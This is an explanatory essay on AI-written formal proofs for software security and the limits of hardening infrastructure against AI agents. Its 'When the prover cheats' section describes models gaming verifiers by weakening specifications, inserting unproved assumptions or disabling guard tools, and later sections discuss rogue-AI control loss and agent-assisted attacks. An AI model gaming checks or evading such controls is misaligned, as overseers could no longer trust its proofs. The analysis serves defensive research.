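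According to EconoTimes, however, the guarantee holds only for a standalone, single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. It covers the chosen entry points, not the rest of the libraries. OpenNET adds that the proofs exclude risks from multithreading, libraries loaded at run time, and incorrect hardware behaviour.

The property is also weak. A library that accepted every forged certificate would satisfy the theorem as long as it didn't crash. Security researchers call a mistake like this a logic bug, and AI can look for those too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. An attacker who can no longer find a memory error in a library could look for logic bugs instead.

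Attackers are also ahead on coverage. Anthropic tests its models against roughly 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points, about thirty times as many as Claude has proofs for. With one attempt at each, Mythos Preview, which is older than today's best model, crashed programs hundreds of times and took full control of ten fully patched targets. Claude also failed to prove some of the theorems it attempted, and Anthropic is publishing those specifications so that others can try.

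### Signal, down to the machine code

Three weeks later, Google DeepMind published proofs of much stronger properties for a single product, the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system of AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. The main ones were:

- Handshake secrecy. When two phones first connect, nobody else can learn the key they agree on.
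- Authentication. If Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, Alice's phone sent it.
- Forward secrecy. Someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security. After a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh secrets.

The last two depend on how Signal changes its keys. In simplified form, each phone computes the next key from the current key kᵢ and a fresh shared secret sᵢ, then deletes the old key:

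kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ, sᵢ)

H is a hash function, so a thief who steals k₅ can't work backwards to k₄, which gives forward secrecy. The thief also can't compute k₆ without s₅, so the stolen key stops being useful once the phones agree on a secret the thief doesn't know. If a programmer forgot to delete old keys or reused an old secret, the app would lose these protections even though the design is sound.

That is why it matters that the agents worked on the code. Chaudhuri and colleagues connect their theorems to the unmodified library, as compiled for the 64-bit Arm processors found in most phones. Project Everest never made that link for its TLS handshake.

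A person guides one agent as it writes the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it establishes the approved specification. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines that describe the security properties and the processor's instructions. The ratio of proof to trusted text is:

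6,500,000 / 26,000 = 250

At a careful 100 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted lines in about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Reading the whole proof at that pace would take more than 30 years. Other projects can reuse the description of the processor, which is part of the trusted text, so the work of checking it should be spread across them.

People may need to read more than that. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines, it comes to 65,000 lines, and the ratio falls to 100 to 1. (Published counts of the proof also vary. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put it at over three million lines.)

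The team tested its specification by putting two old bugs back into the program. In both cases, machine-checked proofs showed that the altered program violated one of the security theorems. This is good evidence that the theorems aren't trivial. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team already knew about both.

In the four-week project, the agents verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages, not the whole library. The proofs exclude key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could work them out and read the messages, and every theorem would still hold. The proofs about message privacy also assume that the attacker has no quantum computer. A separate proof covers a quantum attack on the handshake, but it treats the encryption as perfect.

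### Proofs for ordinary servers

Anthropic's proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V processors, which few servers use. Anthropic concedes that most people run the libraries it studied on x86 or Arm processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas its proofs use a simpler one called musl. The bug fixes carry over to other computers because they change the source code, but the proofs do not, because an x86 program consists of different instructions.

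x86 is harder to handle. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of the same small function, which checks whether two pieces of text are equal. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions. The version of glibc that Leip's team studied has 316, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed. An x86 program using glibc also typically goes through about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code even starts.

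The team, from the security company Zellic and its partner V12, began in mid-September. By 30 October it had a Lean proof covering runs of an x86 program that uses glibc, from launch to exit. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash during start-up, and it assumes the exact processor in the team's test machine and a kernel that grants every memory request.

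This is a demonstration, still a long way from a verified web server. But six weeks is a short time to describe such a complicated processor and prove something useful about it. Verifying the next programs should take less work because their proofs can reuse that description.

### When the prover cheats

A model that earns a reward for every accepted proof can earn it by cheating. It might weaken the specification, or insert a command that tells the verifier to assume whatever hasn't been proved. With enough attempts, it might also exploit a bug in the verifier, like the one in Lean. If each false proof has a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, agents that submit a million of them have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

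Some verifiers have a lot of code that could contain such a flaw. Verus, for example, translates the program into formulas and uses a solver called z3 to determine whether any values could violate the specification, rather than checking a written proof line by line. If z3 finds such values, anyone can check them. But if it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that none exist, there is nothing to inspect, and z3 has had dozens of bugs that could make this result wrong.

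Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, treats both the agents and the solvers as untrusted. The solver has to provide a certificate, a list of small steps that a simple program can check. Take four conditions on two statements, x and y:

1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x or y is false.

No combination of true and false values for x and y satisfies all four conditions. If x is false, condition 1 requires y to be true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. But then condition 3 requires y to be true, which breaks condition 4. A certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

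AI agents wrote all the code and proofs in Philipp's system, including the checkers. People reviewed only the specifications, which the agents could not edit afterwards. For most types of certificate, separate agents built two checkers using different tools, so a false certificate would have to pass both. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed to verify 20 pieces of software. It also exposed errors in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers.

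Philipp also planted defects to see what would get through. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to keep the agents within the rules failed in six places, which Philipp then fixed. One early version of a checker passed verification even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, because the theorem didn't cover the code that printed the result. Fonseca and colleagues studied similar unproved interface code.

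These precautions make it reasonable to accept proofs from an untrusted model. But an agent could still deliberately disable some of the tools, because they run under the same user account as the agents. The system would also protect the specification even if it were mistaken.

### Proving the wrong thing

When proofs are easy to produce, bad specifications become a bigger share of the problem. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifying and modelling software is now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, but their examples are convincing.

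In one case, researchers gave an AI a deliberately false claim from school algebra, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The AI translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of a well-known paper about the algorithm etcd uses. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the programs they described.

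A true theorem about the right program can also be too weak. de Moura, who created Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that, for any data d under a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(d)) = d

This property is useful, but a program that didn't compress anything would also have it, since both steps would return d unchanged. The bigger security problem is that the theorem covers only files the compressor produced, and an attacker would send a file that no compressor made. Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard seems more relevant, because the standard defines the format independently of any one program.

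Engineers can get a good specification without writing it from scratch by using a published standard or, as Anthropic and Theorem showed, fuzz tests. They can also test a specification against software that people already rely on. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. Anthropic then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. According to OpenNET, the results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. Because the proof connected the interpreter to the description, the tests checked the description.

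None of this helps much when nobody has written down what the software should do, as with a bank's old ledger software. A second AI could review a specification that the first one drafted, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the bad specifications. An engineer who knows the pump will still have to read the specification for a pump controller.

### An objection from 1979

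*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that verification could never do for programs what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof, teach it, simplify it and use it in other work, which exposes mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would give them this scrutiny. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED".

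Claude's proofs fit that description well, since nobody will read 180 million lines for pleasure or teach them to students. But the objection is much weaker now, because people no longer need to read a proof to know whether it is valid. They can read the specification and the checker, which are far shorter, and they do argue about these in public, as Kobeissi and Cryspen did over libcrux. They still lose the understanding that comes from working through a proof. If an assumption turns out to be false, engineers may need an AI to find which parts of a huge proof relied on it.

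De Millo and his co-authors had a second objection, which matters more for infrastructure. Real programs change all the time, and they saw no reason to think verifying a changed program would be easier than verifying the original. The seL4 team's experience partly supports them, since re-verifying the kernel after adding one feature took about a person-year.

AI is well suited to this work, much of which is making the same small correction in hundreds of places. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude in a 39,000-line Lean project about Move, a language for smart contracts. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new ideas, one of which took two days. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. If that estimate is right, AI made the work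 four or five times faster. The project used older models than those behind the autumn results.

Category Labs similarly thinks agents could now do more than 95% of the work on its proof for the Monad blockchain, but it hasn't measured this. The proof took people four weeks in 2025.

A change to verified software needs more human work if it also changes the specification. Suppose a utility recompiles its pump controller with a newer compiler. The source code is the same, but the machine instructions differ, so a proof about the old instructions no longer applies. The specification still applies, and AI agents could write a new proof without human help. Now suppose the utility adds an emergency override. Before AI can prove that the controller handles the override correctly, people have to decide whether it may exceed the normal speed limit, who may use it and for how long.

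The large AI-written proofs are only weeks old, so nobody knows how well agents will maintain them through years of changes. This is the most important gap in the evidence on the 1979 objection.

### Does defence keep pace?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate verification, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois is a verification company with an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for code that stays the same, because defenders don't have to redo a proof when attackers get better models.

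Code that changes is harder. Suppose agents can prove p lines of code a month, and each month's changes break the proofs for a fraction b of the code already proved. The proved code stops growing when the agents spend all their time on repairs. At that point its size P satisfies:

b × P = p, so P = p / b

If the agents can prove 50,000 lines a month and changes break 5% of the proofs each month, they can keep at most a million lines proved. Defenders can raise this limit by using faster agents or changing the code less often. A utility can probably go years without adding features to a pump controller. A company that rewrites its website every week would struggle to maintain proofs of anything beyond simple properties such as memory safety.

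Defenders also have the advantage of deciding when to deploy a new version, which this formula leaves out. An operator can keep running the old, proved version until the new one has a proof, so attackers never get to try the unproved version. This works well if a new proof takes a day but badly if it takes a year, which is why AI proof repair matters so much. But if somebody discovers an urgent flaw in an unproved part of the system, the operator may have to choose between installing an unproved fix and leaving the flaw open while agents finish the proof.

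AI now seems able to write proofs fast enough for small, stable components with clear specifications. But attackers can still choose from thousands of entry points that have no proof, and a proof doesn't protect anyone until operators install the software it covers.

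## What stands between a verified component and a hardened grid or bank?

AI models can now prove useful properties of a program in a few weeks, but a water company may have to wait years for a chance to install the program, and it may not run on the company's equipment at all.

### Old equipment and rare outages

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) puts the typical lifetime of industrial control components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. A controller that a utility bought in 2014 may have years of service left, even if its manufacturer has stopped updating it.

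Operators also often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to restart this equipment, so even small updates arrive late. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017), Brandon Wang and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 internet-connected control devices. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days after a flaw was announced. Owners who leave such devices on the internet may be less careful than most, but careful owners are slow too. The rules for the more important parts of the American grid allow 35 days to assess a patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk another way.

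Installing patches faster has its own dangers. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an August letter in which the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned that more flaws and faster patching could disrupt firms whose testing and recovery can't adapt safely. Operators can gain time by blocking an attack before installing the patch. *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Shirudo, an open-source tool that does this on Linux without stopping the service, but many old controllers don't run Linux.

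Certification adds to the delay. If a safety controller is certified with one version of its software, its owner usually has to get any change assessed before using it. Military software faces similar checks, and Executive Gov reports that manufacturers and programme offices typically spend 12 to 18 months analysing code for faults and security flaws. Proofs could replace some of this work, but only if the certifying body accepts them as evidence.

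### Languages without formal semantics

To prove anything about source code, engineers need a formal semantics for the language, a mathematical definition of what each statement does. COBOL, which many banks still use, has no complete formal semantics. Each supplier added its own extensions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* quotes the developers of a modern COBOL compiler, who say that a complete compiler for the 1985 standard won't compile most existing COBOL. In the 1990s, researchers wrote a semantics that they said applied to only 40% of the language.

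Even a compiler setting can change what a program does. If a bank's program declares a variable as four digits long, stores it in 16 bits, and then puts 12,345 into it, the program keeps only the last four digits, 2,345, under one setting of IBM's compiler and the full 12,345 under another. A proof that no payment changes the bank's total could therefore hold under one setting and fail under the other.

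AI could translate the program into a language with better tools. But proving that the translation behaves like the original would require the COBOL semantics that nobody has. The bank could instead run both programs on past transactions and compare the results. Matching results would be good evidence, but they wouldn't cover cases missing from those transactions.

A team could also skip the source language and prove properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic did with its 123 libraries. For a bank, this would require a formal model of its mainframe's processor. Someone would still have to work out what the ledger is supposed to do.

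### Who has a reason to change?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts roughly 150,000 public water systems, and more than nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. In May 2024 the agency said that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected violated basic requirements for assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some still used default passwords. A utility like that will buy what its supplier sells without reading a specification, so the supplier has to put the verified software in the product.

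A supplier may see little reason to pay for formal proofs. Few customers can tell a controller with strong proofs from one that is only advertised as secure, so the supplier may be unable to charge more for the proofs. With open-source libraries, every user benefits, but the maintainers bear most of the cost. AI makes proofs cheaper, but it doesn't give anyone a stronger reason to pay for them.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* questions whether verified code will be adopted even when it exists. Researchers developed miTLS, a verified version of TLS, over ten years, but few people use it. Programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with miTLS, because the two libraries' functions are called differently. CompCert, a verified C compiler, isn't an option in one of the most popular surveys of programmers. When Firefox adopted code from HACL\*, a verified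 cryptographic library, the style of the generated code was an obstacle.

Firefox did adopt it, though, and Apple uses verified cryptography in its own products. In cases like these, one company controls the product and can send everyone an update. Getting verified software into power and water systems is much harder because thousands of operators each have to choose it, buy it and install it.

### Which code should come first?

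The same analysis ranks possible targets by size. It takes seL4 as its reference, at 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, and assumes that effort grows with the square of the number of lines. If AI makes the work s times faster, verifying n lines takes:

20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years

The table applies this formula to its five candidates, with a tenfold speed-up.

| Software | Use | Lines of code | Person-years |
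|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Runs virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 50 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 61 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over networks | 149,000 | 444 |
| KVM | Runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 | 450 |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones, browsers and other programs | 156,000 | 487 |

Verifying Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years without AI, even if verifying seL4 had taken only eight. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore recommends choosing widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning how to get people to use the result.

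It predicted that AI would speed up verification by three to ten times over the next few years. Claude's no-crash proofs suggest a much larger speed-up, at least for that property. But the formula is based on one kernel and a much stronger property, functional correctness. Nobody has shown that AI can prove functional correctness for 150,000 lines of existing code. The formula also leaves out the work of writing specifications. So the size limits are probably too pessimistic now, but the doubts about adoption still apply.

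Size is also only one factor in choosing what to verify. Ammann's programme at ARIA looks for components that many systems rely on or that sit where trusted and untrusted traffic meet. By that test, a thousand lines of code that determine who can connect to a control network may matter more than a whole database.

### Rewriting, verifying or shielding

Engineers can rewrite a component so that it is easy to verify, as Microsoft is doing with new cryptographic code in Rust. This works well when there is a published standard to follow. It is riskier for an old control program, because the new version may lose undocumented behaviour that the plant depends on.

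Verifying the existing code avoids that risk, and if the proof succeeds without changes, nobody has to install anything. This used to be so difficult that DARPA attributes part of the progress in formal methods to giving up on it and developing code and proof together instead. AI may be leading people to try again. But engineers need access to the program and a semantics for it, and they still have to install repairs for any bugs they find.

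The remaining option is to leave the old equipment alone and put a small verified gateway in front of it. Because the gateway is a separate box, operators can replace it without touching the controller. They also avoid a problem NIST describes, where operators lose a manufacturer's support because they installed someone else's software.

Suppose a pump needs only the commands "start", "stop" and "run at x% of full speed", where x is a whole number from 0 to 100. That makes 103 possible commands. The gateway reads each incoming message, discards the original bytes and builds a new message for the controller from a template. Its specification could be:

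Whatever bytes it receives, the gateway sends a command to the pump only if the command is one of the 103 permitted and an operator signed it together with a serial number higher than any the gateway has accepted before.

The serial number stops an attacker from recording a signed "stop" message and replaying it later. The gateway builds a new message instead of forwarding the original because the old controller may have a flaw like Heartbleed, which a malformed but correctly signed message could trigger.

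It also makes testing the controller much more useful. The heartbeat server had far too many possible inputs to test, but an engineer can try all 103 commands on a spare controller. At one command a second, trying every ordered pair would take about six hours. These tests could still miss a flaw that appears only after a particular sequence of ten commands.

Proofcraft's recent work makes seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors a plausible base for such a gateway, because the kernel can isolate the part that handles network traffic from the part that checks signatures. Proofcraft has also started work on system initialisation, which matters because a kernel can enforce only the permissions a system starts with.

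If the plant only needs to report its readings, a one-way link is simpler. It can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant and only a receiver at the office, so nothing can travel back. If plant(x) is the state of the plant after the office sends x, then for any two sequences x and x′:

plant(x) = plant(x′)

A one-way link lets data leave a network but not enter it, and the hardware guarantees this without any proof about software. American guidance for nuclear power stations has called for one-way flow out of their most sensitive networks since 2010. But nobody can send commands or updates in over the link, so staff have to go to the site, and a USB stick they bring could be infected.

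Neither device helps if there is a way round it, such as a modem that a supplier installed years ago for remote support. Finding these connections takes an inventory and a site visit. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in September that getting industrial systems off the internet was still a focus for the agency.

### How much does partial coverage help?

Suppose an attacker can reach 200 components of a utility's network and has a 5% chance of breaking into each one, independently of the others. Suppose also that verified components are unbreakable. The chance that at least one component falls is:

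- with nothing verified, 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%;
- with 180 verified, 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%;
- with 180 verified and 17 of the other 20 isolated, so that the attacker can reach only three unverified ones, 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Even with 90% of the network verified, the attacker succeeds more than half the time. To cut that success rate to 14% by verification alone, the utility would have to verify 197 components, including the oldest and most difficult ones.

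It could also reach the same result by isolating 197 components and verifying none. But most components have to exchange messages to be useful, and verification lets them stay reachable.

Isolation protects the 17 isolated components only while the boundary holds. If the attacker has a 20% chance of getting through it, the overall risk rises from 14% to 24%. The gateway that forms the boundary is therefore one of the best places to use proofs. The three exposed components should come next, because the attacker will improve. If its chance of breaking into each one reaches 50%, the risk from those three alone is 87.5%.

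The independence assumption is unrealistic, since many products contain the same code. If all 20 unverified components had the same possible flaw, either all of them would fail or none would, and the chance of a breach would be 5% instead of 64%.

Sharing code between utilities can leave a country worse off, even though it lowers the chance that any utility is breached. Suppose twenty utilities each run one unverified component, and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each. If the flaws are independent, the attacker will probably break into at least one utility but has practically no chance of breaking into all twenty. If the components share their code, there is a 5% chance of losing all twenty at once. A grid can cope with one failed utility far more easily than with twenty, so widely shared code deserves verification even when each copy seems fairly safe.

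### The programmes under way

ARIA's £20 million call, which opened in May 2026, favours parts that operators can add to existing systems, because infrastructure is hard to change when it relies on old code and has to keep running. Ammann's programme planned to fund three to six "blue teams" with about £2.5–3.5 million each, and an independent red team with £2–3 million. In each eight-week sprint, a blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing the next target.

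The red team can watch the work from the start, so it begins its attack week with some knowledge of the systems. But it may have to attack up to five systems in that week, whereas DARPA's hackers had six weeks for one helicopter.

The call's appendix suggests six targets:

- software that decides which devices may join a private WireGuard network and which others they may reach;
- the part of an SSH server, used for logging in to computers remotely, that is exposed to the network;
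- a TLS 1.3 server that can replace existing ones, with proofs covering both its handshake and its record layer;
- a checkpoint that every output and action of an AI system must pass through;
- a proof checker that withstands deliberately misleading proofs;
- a compartment that limits an AI agent to the tools and files it has permission to use.

ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the work for others to use.

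By October, Ammann's programme was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Another round of applications closed at the end of that month, and decisions were due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. If the first projects started in September as planned, the red team should have completed at least one round of attacks. No results or deployments appear to be public yet.

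Galois' *High Voltage* describes a smaller experiment, which RAND, an American research organisation, conceived and funded. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of C that carry out the WireGuard handshake in the Linux kernel. Galois is using Rocq and Math, Inc. is using Lean. If they fail, they will publish an account of what stopped them.

This is a good target because industrial control networks already use the code. A proof of the version they run would apply without anyone buying new equipment, but the rest of the Linux kernel would remain unverified. As of August, the project had reported no result.

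DARPA has gone furthest towards deployment. Several programmes on DARPA's list address obstacles that also affect civilian infrastructure:

- TRACTOR aims to translate C programs into Rust automatically.
- V-SPELLS develops tools for modernising large, old systems, which U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* recommends to the Army.
- CPM works on dividing existing software into compartments with limited privileges.
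- AMP works on repairing old programs in their compiled form.
- ARCOS tries to automate certification.
- PROVERS is making proof tools usable by ordinary engineers and reducing the work of repairing proofs.

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a programme that pays to move formal methods tools into the armed forces. The programme will also produce a best-practice guide, and DARPA is exploring a scheme to encourage toolmakers to work with defence contractors. Under the programme, the Air Force will use formal methods on its MQ-9 Reaper drone. Executive Gov reports that each joint project with the armed forces will run for two years.

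DARPA says that many of its tools have moved to the armed forces for further development and operational use. It has also applied the tools from its helicopter programme to satellites and self-driving trucks. But the armed forces may have a tool without running a verified system built with it, and they can tell their contractors what to install. DARPA, ARIA and Galois have not announced any verified component from these programmes running in a civilian power grid, waterworks or bank.

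## If infrastructure were hardened, could general AI agents be left unrestricted?

If the ARIA and DARPA programmes succeed and every power grid, waterworks and bank one day runs on verified software, whether people can safely leave general AI agents unrestricted will depend on the four premises of the case for hardening. These are that the routes to catastrophe run through systems people can harden, that hardening arrives in time, that it holds as agents improve, and that society can survive the remaining harm. The third premise is well supported for software. The first is the weakest, because agents can do a lot of damage without breaking into anything.

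### Harm without hacking

A verified gateway is a bounded defence, a protective system with a fixed, specified task. It can enforce its specification against every possible message, but an agent can still do harm through messages that the specification allows or through actions that don't involve the gateway.

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a plot in which terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus. They hire a laboratory to make the DNA and assemble the virus, release it over a populated area from AI-controlled drones, and publicise the attack with AI accounts on social media. Nobody in this plot has to break into a computer, because the terrorists pay the laboratory and could buy the drones too. DNA screening might catch the order, but only if the supplier does it.

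An agent may also have permission to use the system it attacks. To save money, a utility might put an agent in charge of its pumps and give it an operator's signing key. The gateway in front of each pump accepts any correctly signed "stop" command, so the agent could stop every pump in the city during a fire. Engineers could add a verified rule that at least six of the ten pumps must keep running, but the rule would also block operators who needed to stop all ten because the water was contaminated.

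Persuasion can do serious damage through markets. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank failed the next day. The customers were entitled to their money, so a verified ledger would not have blocked the withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank had real losses, but an agent with thousands of convincing social media accounts might be able to start a panic about a healthy bank.

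Agents can also pay people to do physical damage, or use drones to do it themselves. In 2013, gunfire disabled 17 transformers at a California substation, and no proof about the substation's software could have prevented the attack.

Agents would also still have computers to run on, because the hardening proposal protects critical targets, not every laptop, phone and rented server. An agent on these ordinary computers could earn money and prepare other attacks while every power station stayed secure.

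Some dangers might not involve an attack. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks humanity could lose control suddenly to a rogue AI or through what he calls "gradual disempowerment". If companies and governments handed agents one decision after another because the agents made them better or more cheaply, people could end up with little control even though every agent had permission for everything it did.

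Advocates of hardening can reasonably answer some of these objections. Their first premise requires only one defensible checkpoint on each route to catastrophe, and the virus plot has at least one, the DNA order. Some checkpoints aren't software. For example, American authorities contained the 2023 panic by guaranteeing all of the bank's deposits. But this reply expands the proposal from verified infrastructure to the defence of laboratories, banks, public debate and physical sites, and nobody can write a complete specification for most of these. Even for ordinary cybercrime, ARIA attributes only 30–40% of the cost to pure cyber attacks.

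So the first premise is plausible for a blackout that an agent causes over the internet, but not for every route to catastrophe.

### Hardening has a deadline

In *d/acc* (2025), the follow-up to his essay on defensive acceleration, Buterin discusses the objection he found most compelling. Critics from the AI safety community said his plan would work if the world had half a century to prepare, but AGI might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, they argued, speeding up good technology would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous technology.

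That would put superintelligence at the start of 2031, counting from the date of his essay, or about four years from now. If a utility replaces its control equipment evenly over 15 years and buys only verified replacements from today, it will have replaced about 27% of that equipment by then. Gateways could protect some of the older equipment before it is replaced.

Buterin suggests that the law could make the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI took it over in the course of causing a catastrophe. A water company that now gains little by paying for verified controllers would have a financial reason to want them. The incentive would be weaker for a small utility that could never pay for the damage, unless it had to buy insurance and the insurer inspected its equipment.

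While operators wait for verified software, responding faster to attacks may be the best use of their money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) simulates a defender who can pay to find flaws sooner, to respond to attacks sooner, or both. At the lowest attack cost in the simulation, the defender did best by putting all the extra money into response. The expected time under compromise was 0.30 in the model's units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could improve only discovery, and the total cost was 4.10 instead of 6.57. AI is making attacks cheaper, so utilities probably shouldn't neglect monitoring and recovery while they save for verified replacements.

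### What happens when both sides improve?

AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this with a simple model. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds and fixes D of them at random, and neither search affects the other. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is:

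A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the system has 100 flaws and both sides always search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, better tools help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later they help the defender, who eventually runs out of flaws to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They show that four conditions together are enough to produce it:

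- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, some gaps remain that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, with a 90% chance of stopping it. On average, one missile gets through if each side fires 10, and 100 get through if each side fires 1,000. Firing more interceptors at each missile helps, but they would interfere with one another long before they formed a solid wall around the target.

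Formal verification makes defending software look much less like missile defence, because one proof can cover many points of attack at once. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. This is false for most software, but a defender who installs only proved versions can make it nearly true for the proved properties.

Another advantage of proof is that attackers can't wear it down. *The Adversarial Discount* describes two ways in which better AI helps an attacker: it strengthens the attack, and it makes the defender's AI less effective. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the second effect adds this to the attacker's advantage:

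|δ′(a)| × d / δ(a)

Here d is the defender's investment in AI, a is the attacker's, δ(a) is how effective the defender's AI remains, and δ′(a) is how quickly that effectiveness changes as the attacker invests more. A program that recognises suspicious traffic may become less effective as attackers learn to disguise their traffic. A valid proof remains equally effective against attacks within its scope, so for those attacks δ′(a) is zero and the term containing it is also zero.

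These results support the third premise, but only for software that somebody has hardened. If D is zero in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the attacker can exploit every flaw it finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, points out that the optimistic result assumes companies will invest in cyberdefence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also left social engineering and attacks with pathogens for future work. Social engineering may fail their second condition, as missile defence does. A company can train its staff and limit what each person can access, but training can't guarantee that nobody will ever believe a lie.

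### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers can give defenders a head start through differential access, which means choosing who can use a model according to how dangerous it is. They might release a weak hacking tool to everyone, give a stronger one to vetted security researchers, and limit the most dangerous to a few organisations that protect software many others rely on. Anthropic's Project Glasswing limited access to Mythos Preview in this last way.

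In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which suggests that this could work well. Two groups using the same AI model probably will find the same flaws. Suppose an AI model can find 80 of a program's 100 flaws and always finds the same 80. Defenders who use it first can fix all 80, and attackers who get it later will find no unfixed flaws with it. If the two sides' discoveries were independent, the attackers would still find 16 unfixed flaws on average.

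The head start helps defenders only if they can act on what they find, and many utilities install fixes slowly. Attackers may also steal the model, build their own or use an open one that is slightly less capable.

Differential access is also a restriction on AI, even if a mild one. A developer that gives a model to defenders first has to keep everyone else from using it in the meantime. Someone who wants agents to be completely unrestricted can't rely on this head start.

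### Why biology may favour the attacker

Software has several properties that help defenders. People wrote it, so they can rewrite it. They can often state exactly which inputs it should accept. Once they fix a flaw, they can copy the fix to a million computers at almost no cost, though installing it can take time.

Nobody can rewrite the human immune system to reject every dangerous virus. Defenders have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then give it to people one at a time, while the virus copies itself. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed, so a defender can lose to an attacker despite having better AI.

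The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may make this worse. It also warns that well-intentioned research can help attackers. Cybersecurity research carries this risk too, but publishing a software flaw does little harm once everyone has installed the fix, and there is no comparable fix for people to install against a published design for a biological virus.

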